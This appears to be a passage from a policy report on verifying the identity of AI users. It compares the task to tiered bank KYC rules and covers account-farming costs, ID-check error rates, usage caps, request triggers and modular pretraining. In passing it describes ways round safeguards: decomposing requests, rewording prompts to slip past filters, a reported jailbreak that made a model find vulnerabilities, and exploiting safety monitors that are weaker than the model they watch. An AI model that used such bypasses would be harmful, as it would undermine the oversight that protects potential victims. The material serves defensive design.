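| 2 Bis | Official ID and proof of address | Deposits of 15,000 a month, at most 3,000 of them in cash | 132,000 a month, at most 26,400 in cash |
| 3 | Fuller identification through a stricter process | Deposits of 10,000 a month | 88,000 a month |
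| 4 | A complete identification file with copies of documents | None | None |

El Cronista gives limits of 1,000 UDIs for Level 1 and 3,000 UDIs for Level 2, and FATF gives the monthly limit for Level 1. The figures for Levels 3 and 4 are the central bank's long-standing ones.

Suppose a gang wants to deposit 10 million pesos in cash within a month. One Level 4 account could hold it all, but the bank would have a complete file on the owner and would probably ask about the cash. At Level 2, the cap on deposits means the gang would need 379 accounts. The bank knows much less about each Level 2 holder, which is acceptable because the cap limits the damage any one account can do.

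The cap, in turn, depends on the identity check. If one person could open 379 accounts under invented names, the cap would only be a nuisance. With even a light check, the gang needs another real person or another convincing fake for each extra account.

Level 2 Bis allows more money than Level 3 with less paperwork because its extra allowance covers only electronic payments. According to ABM (2026), the Mexican banks' association, a shopkeeper can open the account online with an official ID and proof of address, and without a tax number. The shop can receive up to 15,000 UDIs, five times as much as at Level 2, but the cash limit is still 3,000 UDIs. The central bank raised the limit only for electronic payments, which are safer because they usually come from accounts whose holders another bank has already checked. The gang with 10 million pesos in cash would still need 379 accounts.

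According to SCJN's *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación* (2026), a digest from Mexico's Supreme Court, banks have 18 months from July 2026 to adapt their systems to offer the new level. Some shops may therefore not get it until January 2028.

Nigeria sets its account caps in naira, and inflation has reduced their real value. The central bank's first circular (CBN, 2013) let customers open a lowest-tier account with basic details and a photograph, pay in up to 20,000 naira at a time and hold up to 200,000. After complaints about the limits, CBN (2016) raised them to 50,000 and 300,000, and set those of the second tier at 100,000 and 500,000. Youverify, which sells identity checks in Nigeria, still lists the lowest tier's maximum balance as 300,000 in 2026, although prices have risen several-fold since 2016. It also reports that customers at this tier now need a bank verification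 number or national identity number, which would make the account harder to open even as inflation has made it less useful.

### Did more people get accounts?

The share of Mexican adults with an account rose from 27 percent in 2011 to 49 percent in 2022, according to the World Bank's Global Findex surveys, but it's hard to say how much the account levels contributed. The share fell from 39 percent in 2014 to 37 percent in 2017, with the same levels in place throughout. Smartphones, welfare payments into accounts and new online banks all arrived in the same period, and there is no data on what would have happened without the levels. ABM counts 116 million mobile banking contracts in Mexico, but one person can hold several.

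Half of Mexican adults still had no account eleven years after the reform, and in 2025 FATF put the worldwide number of people without one at about 1.4 billion. Many of them have too little money to need a bank, and changing identity rules won't help them. But over-compliance was common enough that FATF added a remedy to its standards. A bank risks a large fine if it lets in a launderer, but loses very little income if it turns away an honest street vendor. AI providers face a similar imbalance, since the press would report a single attack traced to their model but not the refusal of a thousand researchers.

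### What carries over to AI

Usage caps carry over well from banking to AI where harm grows with volume. Suppose an AI provider lets an unverified account scan ten programs a day for flaws. That is enough for a student, but a gang that wants to scan 5,000 companies' software in a day would need 500 accounts. As in Mexico, the cap works only if opening that many accounts is expensive. It also needs regular adjustment. Inflation made Nigeria's caps stricter in effect, whereas a cap on AI use becomes looser as models improve, because the same ten scans find more flaws.

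Step-up checks can also work for AI access. A user can start with an email address and provide more information only on reaching a limit, as a Mexican shopkeeper does when moving from Level 2 to Level 2 Bis. One proposal for biology tools directly copies a three-tier KYC scheme. Shah and colleagues' design delays the permission check until a conversation reaches a dual-use capability, similar to the insurer's check at the payout.

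An AI provider may be better placed than a bank to monitor its customers. The bank sees amounts, dates and names, and has to guess what a payment was for. The provider can read the conversation, unless it has promised a business customer not to keep it. If the hospital's engineer has said that she tests patient-record systems and then asks about the controls of a power plant, the provider can see the mismatch in the text. She may have changed jobs, so the provider should ask before it closes her account.

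Correspondent banking also has a close counterpart in AI. Many companies build products on an AI model and pass their users' requests to the provider, which never deals with those users directly. A correspondent bank in that position has to assess the other bank's controls before it accepts that bank's transactions. An AI provider could likewise ask the company how it checks its users, and limit the company's access if those checks are weak. It would be harder for AI providers to copy the rule that lets banks rely on another firm's checks, because FATF allows this only when the other firm is supervised, and a software company that resells access to a model usually has no supervisor for this.

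### Where the comparison fails

Mexico's regulators can tolerate weak checks at Level 2 because a cap on deposits limits how much money criminals can launder. If ten of 1,000 account holders are launderers, together they can deposit at most ten times the cap, or 264,000 pesos a month. This also limits the harm, because laundering a small amount of money does only a small amount of harm.

Some AI capabilities have no such ceiling. If each of the 1,000 accounts that asked about the hospital's software gets one answer a day, all ten malicious senders among them will have the exploit by the first evening, and one of them may be able to shut down a hospital with it. Only a cap of zero would prevent this. For a capability like this, the provider has to do its checking before the first answer, and the light check and small allowance that made Level 2 safe would not work.

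Banks can also sometimes undo a mistake. They can freeze an account, and a court can order the money returned. An AI provider can close an account but can't take back answers the user has already received.

The other gap is that AI providers have only parts of a shared reporting system. A launderer turned away by one bank may try another, but the financial intelligence unit can connect the two attempts if both banks report them. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the US law that requires online services, including AI companies, to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, though it covers only one crime. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents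 to the state's emergency services office. Both laws cover events such as deaths or a developer losing control of a model, but neither creates a general duty to report a user who seems to be preparing an attack.

AI companies can also share warnings voluntarily, and in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement under which its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. But a provider that names a customer in a voluntary exchange doesn't get the legal protection that a bank has when it reports one in good faith, so it takes a risk if its suspicion is wrong. A ransomware gang that loses its account with one provider can therefore apply to another, which may know nothing about the gang.

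Shared supervision would also matter to honest users. Under the 2025 rules, a bank supervisor is supposed to notice when a bank demands more of customers than the risk justifies. If an AI provider wrongly rejects a security researcher, the researcher can appeal to the provider but usually has no supervisor to turn to.

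## What each kind of check proves

How much a gang must pay for each extra account depends on what the provider checks. Six checks are common: an email address, a phone number, a payment card, a government document with a selfie, a business registration, and a professional or institutional credential. An attacker can pass the email check for about a cent, while a credential may take years to earn. The checks can't be ranked on a single scale, because a nursing licence is better evidence than a passport of what someone is qualified to do, but worse evidence of who is presenting it.

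### Email addresses

A confirmed email address gives the provider a way to reach the user, but doesn't reliably establish the user's name, age or country. The check takes an honest user a few seconds and costs the provider almost nothing.

Confirming an email address is nearly as cheap for a dishonest user as for an honest one. *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, a 2014 paper by Google researchers, reported that sellers offered webmail accounts for $5 to $8 per thousand. At those prices, 500 accounts would cost a gang at most $4, though the prices are too old to give more than an order of magnitude.

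### Phone numbers

A phone check shows that the user controls a number, but it doesn't establish who they are. Most people have only one or two numbers, though, so the check stops an ordinary banned user from immediately opening another account. The provider only has to send a text message, and the check takes the user little effort.

The check is much weaker against people willing to pay. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers charge for a phone verification, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The gang's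 500 accounts would cost $2,465 at the Japanese price and $130 at the US price.

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. A phone check therefore gets much of its strength from national rules that an AI provider doesn't control. If the provider accepts numbers from many countries, an attacker can buy whichever is cheapest. Prices also vary by platform, from a worldwide average of $0.08 for Shopify to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

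### Payment cards

A successful payment shows that the card works, but not whose it is. Stripe, a payments company, sells account ownership checks as a separate product. According to Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities*, a business can check a user's documents and then confirm that the user owns a linked bank account.

A card is more useful after something has gone wrong. If police investigate a ransom attack, they can use the card number to find the bank, which can name its customer when the law requires it. This won't identify an attacker who paid with a gift card or somebody else's card.

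A provider can refuse to open a second account on the same card, but many people have several cards. The subscription price does more to limit accounts. At $20 a month each, 500 subscriptions would cost the gang $10,000 a month, compared with a single payment of $130 for the phone numbers. Honest users who were going to subscribe anyway pay nothing extra, but a student who wanted the free version has to pay or go without.

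### Government documents with a selfie

A document check is the first of the six checks to tie an account to a legal identity. It tests whether the document is genuine, whether the selfie matches its portrait, and whether the selfie shows a live person. Stripe's *Identity* explains that the face comparison is meant to stop people from using stolen documents. Only the test of the document itself can catch a forgery.

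A system can make two kinds of error at each stage. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, defines a rate for each in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), which covers documents. The false accept rate is the share of fraudulent attempts that the system confirms as genuine, and the false reject rate is the share of honest attempts that it denies. Making a system stricter usually lowers the false accept rate and raises the false reject rate, so a vendor's figure for one means little without the other.

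In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began testing commercial systems on each stage separately, in a series called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. The systems performed worst on the document stage. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that seven systems examined genuine Maryland and California IDs along with fakes from a DHS investigations lab. Only two met the department's limit for false accepts, three met its limit for false rejects, and one met both. One system rejected more than 97 percent of the genuine documents and accepted more than 10 percent of the fakes, so it accepted fakes at more than three times the rate of genuine IDs.

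Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* gives the limit for each type of error as 10 percent. Microblink, which sells document checks, says its system was the only one of the seven to stay below that limit throughout, accepting 0.88 percent of fakes and rejecting 3.15 percent of genuine IDs. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains that after an earlier round, DHS advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10 percent, and NIST adopted the advice in its current guidelines.

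Face comparison went much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a trial of 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met every DHS limit, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* lists those limits as 5 percent of legitimate users rejected and 0.05 percent of impostors accepted. Three systems rejected more than half of the legitimate users.

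The impostor figures come from pairing strangers at random. When DHS compared people of similar age, sex and race, the median system made 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 systems still performed acceptably. This comparison is more relevant to an AI provider, because someone who borrows a cousin's passport will look more like its owner than a random stranger would.

The results for detecting fake faces fell between the other two. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 18 systems. Ten kept wrongful rejections of live people within the limit, but only four caught enough of the fakes. Paravision's system accepted 1.7 percent of fakes, rejected under 0.5 percent of live users and took 2.3 seconds. A system from Idemia Public Security that requires user interaction accepted 3.3 percent of fakes, rejected 4.8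 percent of live users and took 23 seconds.

AI-generated images make any such figure outdated. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes an evaluation NIST is developing, in which detectors are trained on older fakes and then tested on both older and newer ones. A detector that does well only on the older fakes would give a provider false confidence.

### The whole check, its price and repeat users

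Laboratory tests of a check's parts miss some of the failures that occur when people use the whole check at home. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues had 3,991 people try complete checks from five vendors on their own phones in 2023 and 2024. The best product rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users, three others rejected between 14 and 16 percent, and the fifth rejected 53.1 percent. One of the five products rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than its overall error rate could explain.

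The study's rates are probably higher than a live service's would be, because participants didn't learn that they had failed and so had no reason to retake a bad photo. Stripe says poor images are the most common reason for wrongly rejecting legitimate users. But the study left out people who gave up partway, and a live service loses those people too.

Of the 1,000 accounts that asked about the hospital's software, 990 belonged to honest users. At the best rate, the check would reject about 104 of these users on their first try, while malicious senders who used their own passports would normally pass.

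Document-and-selfie checks are inexpensive. Trust Swiftly's *Identity Verification Pricing Comparison (2026 Update)* (2026), a vendor's survey of public list prices in October, puts most of them between about 50 cents and $2. Stripe charges $1.50. Persona's *Plans Overview* lists the smallest plan at $250 a month for 500 checks, plus $1.50 for each extra check, so checking all 1,000 accounts in one month would cost $1,000. Stronger proofing costs more, and Trust Swiftly lists one company that charges $4 for a check meant to meet IAL2 and $25 for a meeting with a trusted referee.

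In mid-2025 the US government's Login.gov charged agencies more for proofing than for authentication: $3 for a user in the year of proofing, compared with ten cents per active user per month for authentication, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov to accept passports soon, mDLs by next March*. GSA's *Login.gov Strengthens Service for the Public and Agency Partners* says the service has since announced lower prices.

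Document checks limit multiple accounts well, but only if the provider compares names and birth dates as well as document numbers, since one person may have a passport, a driver's licence and a national identity card. Finding duplicate accounts by comparing faces is difficult because false matches increase with the number of enrolled users. A system that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000 works well for comparing a selfie with one passport, but would produce about 100 false matches if the provider compared a new user with a million enrolled faces.

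### Anthropic's check on Claude users

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a document-and-selfie check, supplied by Persona, for some Claude users. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. The document must be legible, undamaged and in date, and must include a photo. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, photocopies, temporary paper IDs, student cards or employee badges.

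Anthropic also refuses mobile driver's licences, although NIST ranks them above the plastic ones that Anthropic accepts. Requiring physical documents gives Anthropic one procedure that works in most countries, but it excludes better evidence that some users already have on their phones.

Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use "certain capabilities", during a routine platform integrity check, or as part of another safety or compliance measure. Its help page doesn't list the capabilities, so users can't learn from it which requests will require a passport. The other triggers needn't depend on what the user asks the model to do, so the check depends only partly on capability. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reported that an Anthropic engineer said in June 2026 that a related privacy-policy update affected only a small subset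 of users.

Persona collects and holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic is the data controller, which means it decides how Persona may use the data and how long to keep it. Anthropic's staff can open a record on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or use identity data to train models. It will disclose the data when valid legal process requires it.

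Users who pass verification can still lose their accounts. An earlier version of Anthropic's page listed reasons a verified user could be banned, including being under 18 and having opened the account in an unsupported location. For example, a 16-year-old's genuine passport would confirm their identity but also show that they are underage.

In the earlier version, Anthropic covered only individuals and said the process typically took less than five minutes. It later added verification for organizations and removed webcams from its equipment list, so applicants now need a phone with a camera.

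### Business registration

Someone applying on behalf of an organization gives Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number, and has a photo ID and phone ready for the personal check. A provider can use the registration number to look the company up in an official register, confirm that it exists, and often see when it was formed and who its directors are.

A company register is evidence about the company and a passport is evidence about the applicant, but neither shows that the applicant works for the company. Many registers are public, so someone can know a hospital's registration number without working there. The provider needs another step to check this, such as contacting the hospital using details the provider found independently. It also has to look for the beneficial owner to learn who controls the company, and ask for evidence of the company's work to learn what the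 company does.

An employee of an established firm can supply its company details in minutes, but an independent researcher may have no company to register. Looking up a number takes the provider little effort, while checking ownership and authority takes staff time.

Checking a company's registration only moderately limits one person's ability to open multiple accounts, because one person can form several companies, often cheaply. A provider can strengthen this limit by tying each company to a person. When OpenAI introduced organization verification in 2025, one person's government ID could verify only one organization every 90 days.

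### Professional and institutional credentials

A security certificate, a medical licence or a university post can show training or a role. But a provider that receives a certificate as a PDF knows only that the applicant has the file. The provider can check with the issuing body whether the certificate is real and still valid.

Software can check this automatically when the credential is digital, because the issuer signs the data and can revoke the credential later. The software costs little. Microsoft lets organizations that subscribe to its identity service issue, verify or revoke credentials up to 50,000 times a month at no extra charge. If the issuer doesn't offer digital credentials, the provider's staff have to read the evidence and perhaps write to a professional body. Of the six checks, this one requires by far the most time and money from someone who doesn't already have the credential,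 since qualifying can take years.

The provider still has to establish that the applicant is the person named on the licence, usually by adding a document check. It can then limit how many accounts each person opens by allowing one per licence number. This works well in a profession with a single register, but less well where people can collect certificates from several bodies.

### Identity, attributes and intent

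If the hospital's engineer passed all six checks, the provider would know her identity with some confidence. Her name and date of birth come from a government document, and her date of birth will never change. Her attributes go out of date at different speeds. She will probably keep her nationality, but she could leave the hospital tomorrow, and the provider would still treat her as part of the hospital's security team until it checked again. A check on employment therefore needs an expiry date.

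Providers can also check an attribute without learning a name. A university could sign in one of its biologists and tell the provider only that the user works in a laboratory. This reveals less personal data than a passport, but the provider can't trace misuse to a person on its own. The university could still identify the user if it kept a record.

No issuer can certify intent. Besides the statement of intended use that Shah and colleagues proposed, the provider can ask to see the hospital's written permission to test its systems, which the hospital can confirm. That permission would not cover a request to break into another company's network, but an engineer who has it could still sell what she finds.

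### When the rule depends on nationality

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government imposed a rule that depended entirely on nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

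Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, links the directive to concern about technologies essential to national security and to a dispute over a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that it should have refused to look for. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

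Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". TNW's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* described the result as a nationality restriction that became a global outage.

The document check that Anthropic had introduced two months earlier was poorly suited to establishing whether someone is a US citizen. It accepts driver's licences, but as Gizmodo pointed out, most US states don't record citizenship on them, and foreigners living in the country on a visa can get one. A US passport would have proved its holder's citizenship, but many Americans don't have one. A foreign passport doesn't prove that its holder isn't a US citizen, since some people hold both nationalities.

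Business customers were a further problem because Anthropic doesn't deal directly with the people who use their software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the restriction could cover internal tools and autonomous agents as well as direct logins. Employers would have had to check nationality themselves. Steptoe, another law firm, observed in *The Weekly Inference* that global firms might end up basing staff access to a tool on citizenship instead of role.

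The order also barred every foreign national, so a check could not wrongly pass even one. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign nationals and a check wrongly passed one in 1,000, 100,000 barred people would still have had access. A check that wrongly rejected 10 percent of American users would have shut out millions of them.

Access returned even though none of these problems had been solved. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the set included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. A list of approved organizations is much easier to apply than a rule about each user's citizenship. Anthropic also trained a new safeguard classifier that blocked the reported technique more than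 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available to their respective users the next day.

Even a perfect nationality check would have been a crude way to prevent attacks. Under the order, an American planning to extort a hospital could have kept access to Fable 5, but a foreign engineer at Anthropic who had helped build its safeguards could not have.

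### The checks against their purposes

The ratings below assume that the provider uses each check alone, except that business registration includes a document check on the applicant. They are judgments based on evidence about strength and price, not the results of a single test.

| Check | Limiting accounts | Tracing misuse | Excluding barred people | Showing qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
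| Email address | Very weak: about a cent or less per account in 2014 | Weak: the name may be invented | Very weak | None, unless an employer or university controls the address |
| Phone number | Weak: $0.08 to $4.93 on average in the countries cited | Depends on whether the phone company identified the owner | Very weak | None |
| Payment card | Moderate, mainly because of the subscription price | Moderate, through the bank | Weak: the provider sees a name but doesn't verify it | None |
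| Government document and selfie | Strong if the provider looks for repeat users | Strong if it also keeps the chat log | Strong for people already on a list | None |
| Business registration | Moderate: one person can form several companies | Strong for the applicant, weaker for other users at the company | Covers the applicant and company, but not hidden owners | Weak: the company exists, but its work needs separate evidence |
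| Professional or institutional credential | Strong with a single register of licences, otherwise moderate | Moderate, through the issuer | Weak unless the issuer confirms a name and birth date | Strong for the field it covers, if the issuer confirms that it is current |

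## Which risks should raise the level of verification

A provider that knows what each check proves still needs a rule for when to require it. The rule could depend on what the model can do, what the user asks for, how much or in what form they use it, or how they have behaved. Each of these triggers catches some dangerous uses, misses others, and makes some harmless people prove who they are.

### What the model can do

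Toh and Jain set access tiers by grading the AI system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of misuse in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest of the four grades sets the tier, so a harmless declared purpose can't offset a high grade on another criterion. For example, only vetted organizations may use a model offered for teaching if its capability puts it in the top tier. Because the tier depends on the system, the provider doesn't have to assess each request, and users can't change the tier by rewording one.

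The rule is too strict when someone asks a powerful model for something trivial. A model that can find unknown software flaws can also suggest a recipe, and under this rule a user would have to belong to a vetted organization to ask it for one. A provider can reduce the problem by offering the dangerous capability in a separate model that ordinary requests don't need. OpenAI did this in August 2026 when it added a higher tier with a more advanced cybersecurity model to its Daybreak security programme, as Moon reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives the model's name as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

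The opposite error is to overlook a weak model that someone uses for dangerous work. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs and normally avoids toxic ones. In 2021, two researchers made it favor toxic molecules instead, as an experiment. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 within a few hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. No test of general capability would have put MegaSyn in a high tier, but Toh and Jain's grade for consequences might have, since they place systems for biological design above general-purpose systems of equal capability.

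Nobody could have checked the identities of MegaSyn's users, because the researchers who used it had built it themselves from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers keep such models on their own servers, filter out highly toxic results and approve researchers who need them. They accept that some attackers would train their own models, but think it is worthwhile to reduce the number who can.

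### What the user asks for

If the content of a request triggers the identity check, the cook is never checked, while someone requesting an exploit is checked on any of the provider's models. Checks then match the danger more closely, but the provider has to recognize dangerous requests. Anderljung and Hazell found that image filters of the time both blocked harmless requests and missed harmful ones. DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A user who wanted a violent image could ask for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

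The wording of a software question often doesn't reveal the sender's intent, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns. But a provider that uses content only to trigger verification just has to recognize that the conversation is about exploits, which is easier than detecting intent. A false alarm also does less harm, since an honest user has to pass a check instead of losing the answer.

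This trigger still fails against a decomposition attack if none of the parts is recognizably about an exploit.

### How much, and in what form

Some uses are harmful only in bulk. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid program, and officials took them seriously until the student told them how the comments had been written. One comment would have done little damage, and a filter that checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong, so a limit on volume would have worked better.

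How an AI system is used matters because an agent can act without waiting for a person. Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. A grade of 3 or 4 moves a system towards the top tier even if its capability alone would not. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum says that hackers' skill and time limit attacks that rely on people, but an automated attack could run continuously against many targets.

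Requiring more verification above a set number of requests (a volume trigger) penalizes heavy users with ordinary purposes. For example, a software company whose agent reviews every change to its own code may send a million requests a month, none of them about anyone else's systems. Like a usage cap, a volume trigger suits only harms that grow with volume, such as spam and mass scanning.

### How the user behaves

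A provider can also look for patterns over time. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of someone who sends many queries in an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques. A filter might not flag any single query, but the sequence looks like preparation for an attack.

A pattern of requests that suggests misuse can also look like a student working through a security course. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that it's hard to define abusive patterns without flagging harmless research or invading users' privacy. A new account has no history to check, and by the time a pattern is clear on an older account, the user has already received most of the answers.

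Anderljung and Hazell note that detection works better when its details are secret, just as speed cameras work better when drivers don't know where they are. Keeping behavioural thresholds secret is reasonable, because attackers would otherwise know how far they can go. But secrecy is a poor policy for content that triggers verification, because honest researchers need to know in advance which work will require a passport or a certificate.

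The triggers fail on different cases, so a provider can combine them. The hospital's engineer would need only an email address to use a powerful model for ordinary work. Her first request for a working exploit would prompt an identity check, and pointing an agent at thousands of programs would prompt a review of her employer's authority to test them. If she then turned to the controls of a power plant, the provider would ask her to explain her purpose.

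### Wybitul's access controls

Wybitul's 2025 proposal is the most detailed design for a content trigger. The provider refuses every grey-zone request, meaning one whose harm depends on who is asking, until the user passes the check for that kind of content. An attacker who splits a forbidden question into parts then needs credentials as well as careful wording.

The provider first works with experts to divide each sensitive field into content categories. Existing rules are a starting point, but they usually cover whole organisms or compounds, and Wybitul wants smaller units. For a dangerous pathogen, experts would separate knowledge of how to obtain it from knowledge of how to grow it, purify it and use the specialized equipment. They would then judge how often each piece is used for harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because it lists the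 ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

The provider then sets a verification rule for each category. Wybitul illustrates this with pathogen biology:

| Risk | Example | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | ID check |
| High | Which features of viral surface proteins antibodies recognize | Biosafety certification |

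For moderate risk, Wybitul suggests either a commercial identity service or ORCID, a registry that gives researchers a permanent number. Anyone can register with ORCID under any name, so relying on it would leave a much weaker audit trail than a passport check.

While the model writes its answer, the system classifies the output and looks up whether the user may see that category. If the system is confident that the content is restricted, it refuses and tells the user which check would give them access. If it is unsure, it can let the model finish but log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it. The provider can also switch to a version of the model steered away from the subject, or tighten the limits on users who keep trying.

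Classifying the output is the hardest part. One option Wybitul considers, which Shah and colleagues also proposed, is to give users separate models, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of them. Another is to use ordinary safeguard classifiers, which already exist. These are often weaker than the model they monitor, because a slow classifier would delay every answer, and attackers can exploit this gap in capability.

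The third way is to concentrate each kind of restricted knowledge in its own module inside a single model. A question about viruses would activate the virology module, and a program outside the model would detect this and check the user's authorization. An attacker who kept the module from activating would avoid the check but lose the knowledge inside it. When Wybitul published the proposal, this idea was entirely theoretical, and nobody had tested any of the three methods for sorting content by risk.

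### Can developers make knowledge removable?

A year later, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested a version of the third idea in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They trained a model on general text plus small collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each of these four subjects had its own module. When a batch of training text was about virology, the virology module always learned from it, the shared part of the model learned from it only some of the time, and the other three modules were inactive. The developer can later remove a subject by switching off its module.

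Roland and colleagues compared the modular model with separate models, each trained for one combination of subjects with the restricted text left out. At 800 million parameters, the modular model performed close to the separate models on both the subjects it kept and those it lost, at about a fifth of the training cost. Restoring the missing knowledge with a small amount of extra training was about as hard in the modular model as in the separate models, and much harder than in a model that had learned everything and then been trained to forget. The results held in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal was more effective in larger models.

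Modules did best when the labels were poor. In one test, only half the training text had a subject label. The separate models learned restricted subjects from the unlabelled half, and did as well on them as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through its training. The modular model did as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through. Even a model that never studied virology scores well above zero, because it can predict much of a virology paper from general knowledge of English and science.

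In their design, unlike Wybitul's, the provider rather than the model decides which modules to switch on for a given user, before the conversation starts. This avoids the weakest part of Wybitul's design, its reliance on a classifier to recognize dangerous answers. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so a vetted virologist could have the virology module without the cybersecurity one.

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some capabilities may be too closely linked to separate. A module can isolate papers on cybersecurity, but the skill of finding flaws in code may be inseparable from the skill of writing it. They haven't tested the method at the scale of leading models, or shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

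### Where the 0.85 percent comes from

Wybitul argues that even a crude system would bother few people. If it required verification for every question related to pathogens, however innocent, Wybitul estimates that 0.85 percent of queries would be affected. Wybitul treats this figure as an upper limit because a real system would be more selective. For comparison, one set of safeguard classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5 percent of queries.

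The estimate comes from a dataset of a million anonymized conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude, which Anthropic had sorted by topic. Wybitul added up the shares of all topics whose descriptions contained fragments such as "virus", "microb", "immune" or "neuro", excluding those with fragments such as "nutri" or "agric". A similar count for all of biology gave 2.98 percent.

The estimate is a sensible rough figure, but not a strict upper limit. The fragment "neuro" brings in brain research unrelated to pathogens, which raises the estimate. A question about viruses under a topic labelled "homework help" would not be counted, which lowers it. The data also leave out businesses that reach the model through their own software, including any drug companies.

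The share of queries that trigger the check also understates the share of users who meet it. If every query had an independent 0.85 percent chance of touching on pathogens, 57 percent of people would meet the check at least once in 100 queries. The real share is surely lower because biologists ask most of the biology questions, but then the burden falls on the people with the best reasons to ask. Wybitul suggests that providers first measure the burden with a partial rollout, which would give better evidence than counting keywords.

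### Capability thresholds and differential access

Two approaches in cybersecurity start from the model's capability instead. In one, AI companies publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compares four ways to set these thresholds. The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more risk. Estimating the risk itself would be ideal, but nobody can do so reliably. Scenarios of specific harms are hard to define and test. Most companies therefore compromise and set thresholds by capability.

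AI companies' thresholds focus on two dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. They differ in details such as the attacker's skill. In January 2026, Amazon's threshold referred to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, while one of Microsoft's referred to attackers of low to medium skill. Many thresholds also depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges have no agreed definition. Two companies could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether to restrict it, so a user might need a passport at one and only an email address at the other.

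In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt describe the other approach, differential access, as shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The developer promotes access to low-risk capabilities, for example by releasing a model openly or offering discounts to security teams. It manages access to riskier capabilities by vetting users and giving each group only what it needs. It denies access by default to the most dangerous capabilities, such as a tool that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state, and makes exceptions for a few defenders.

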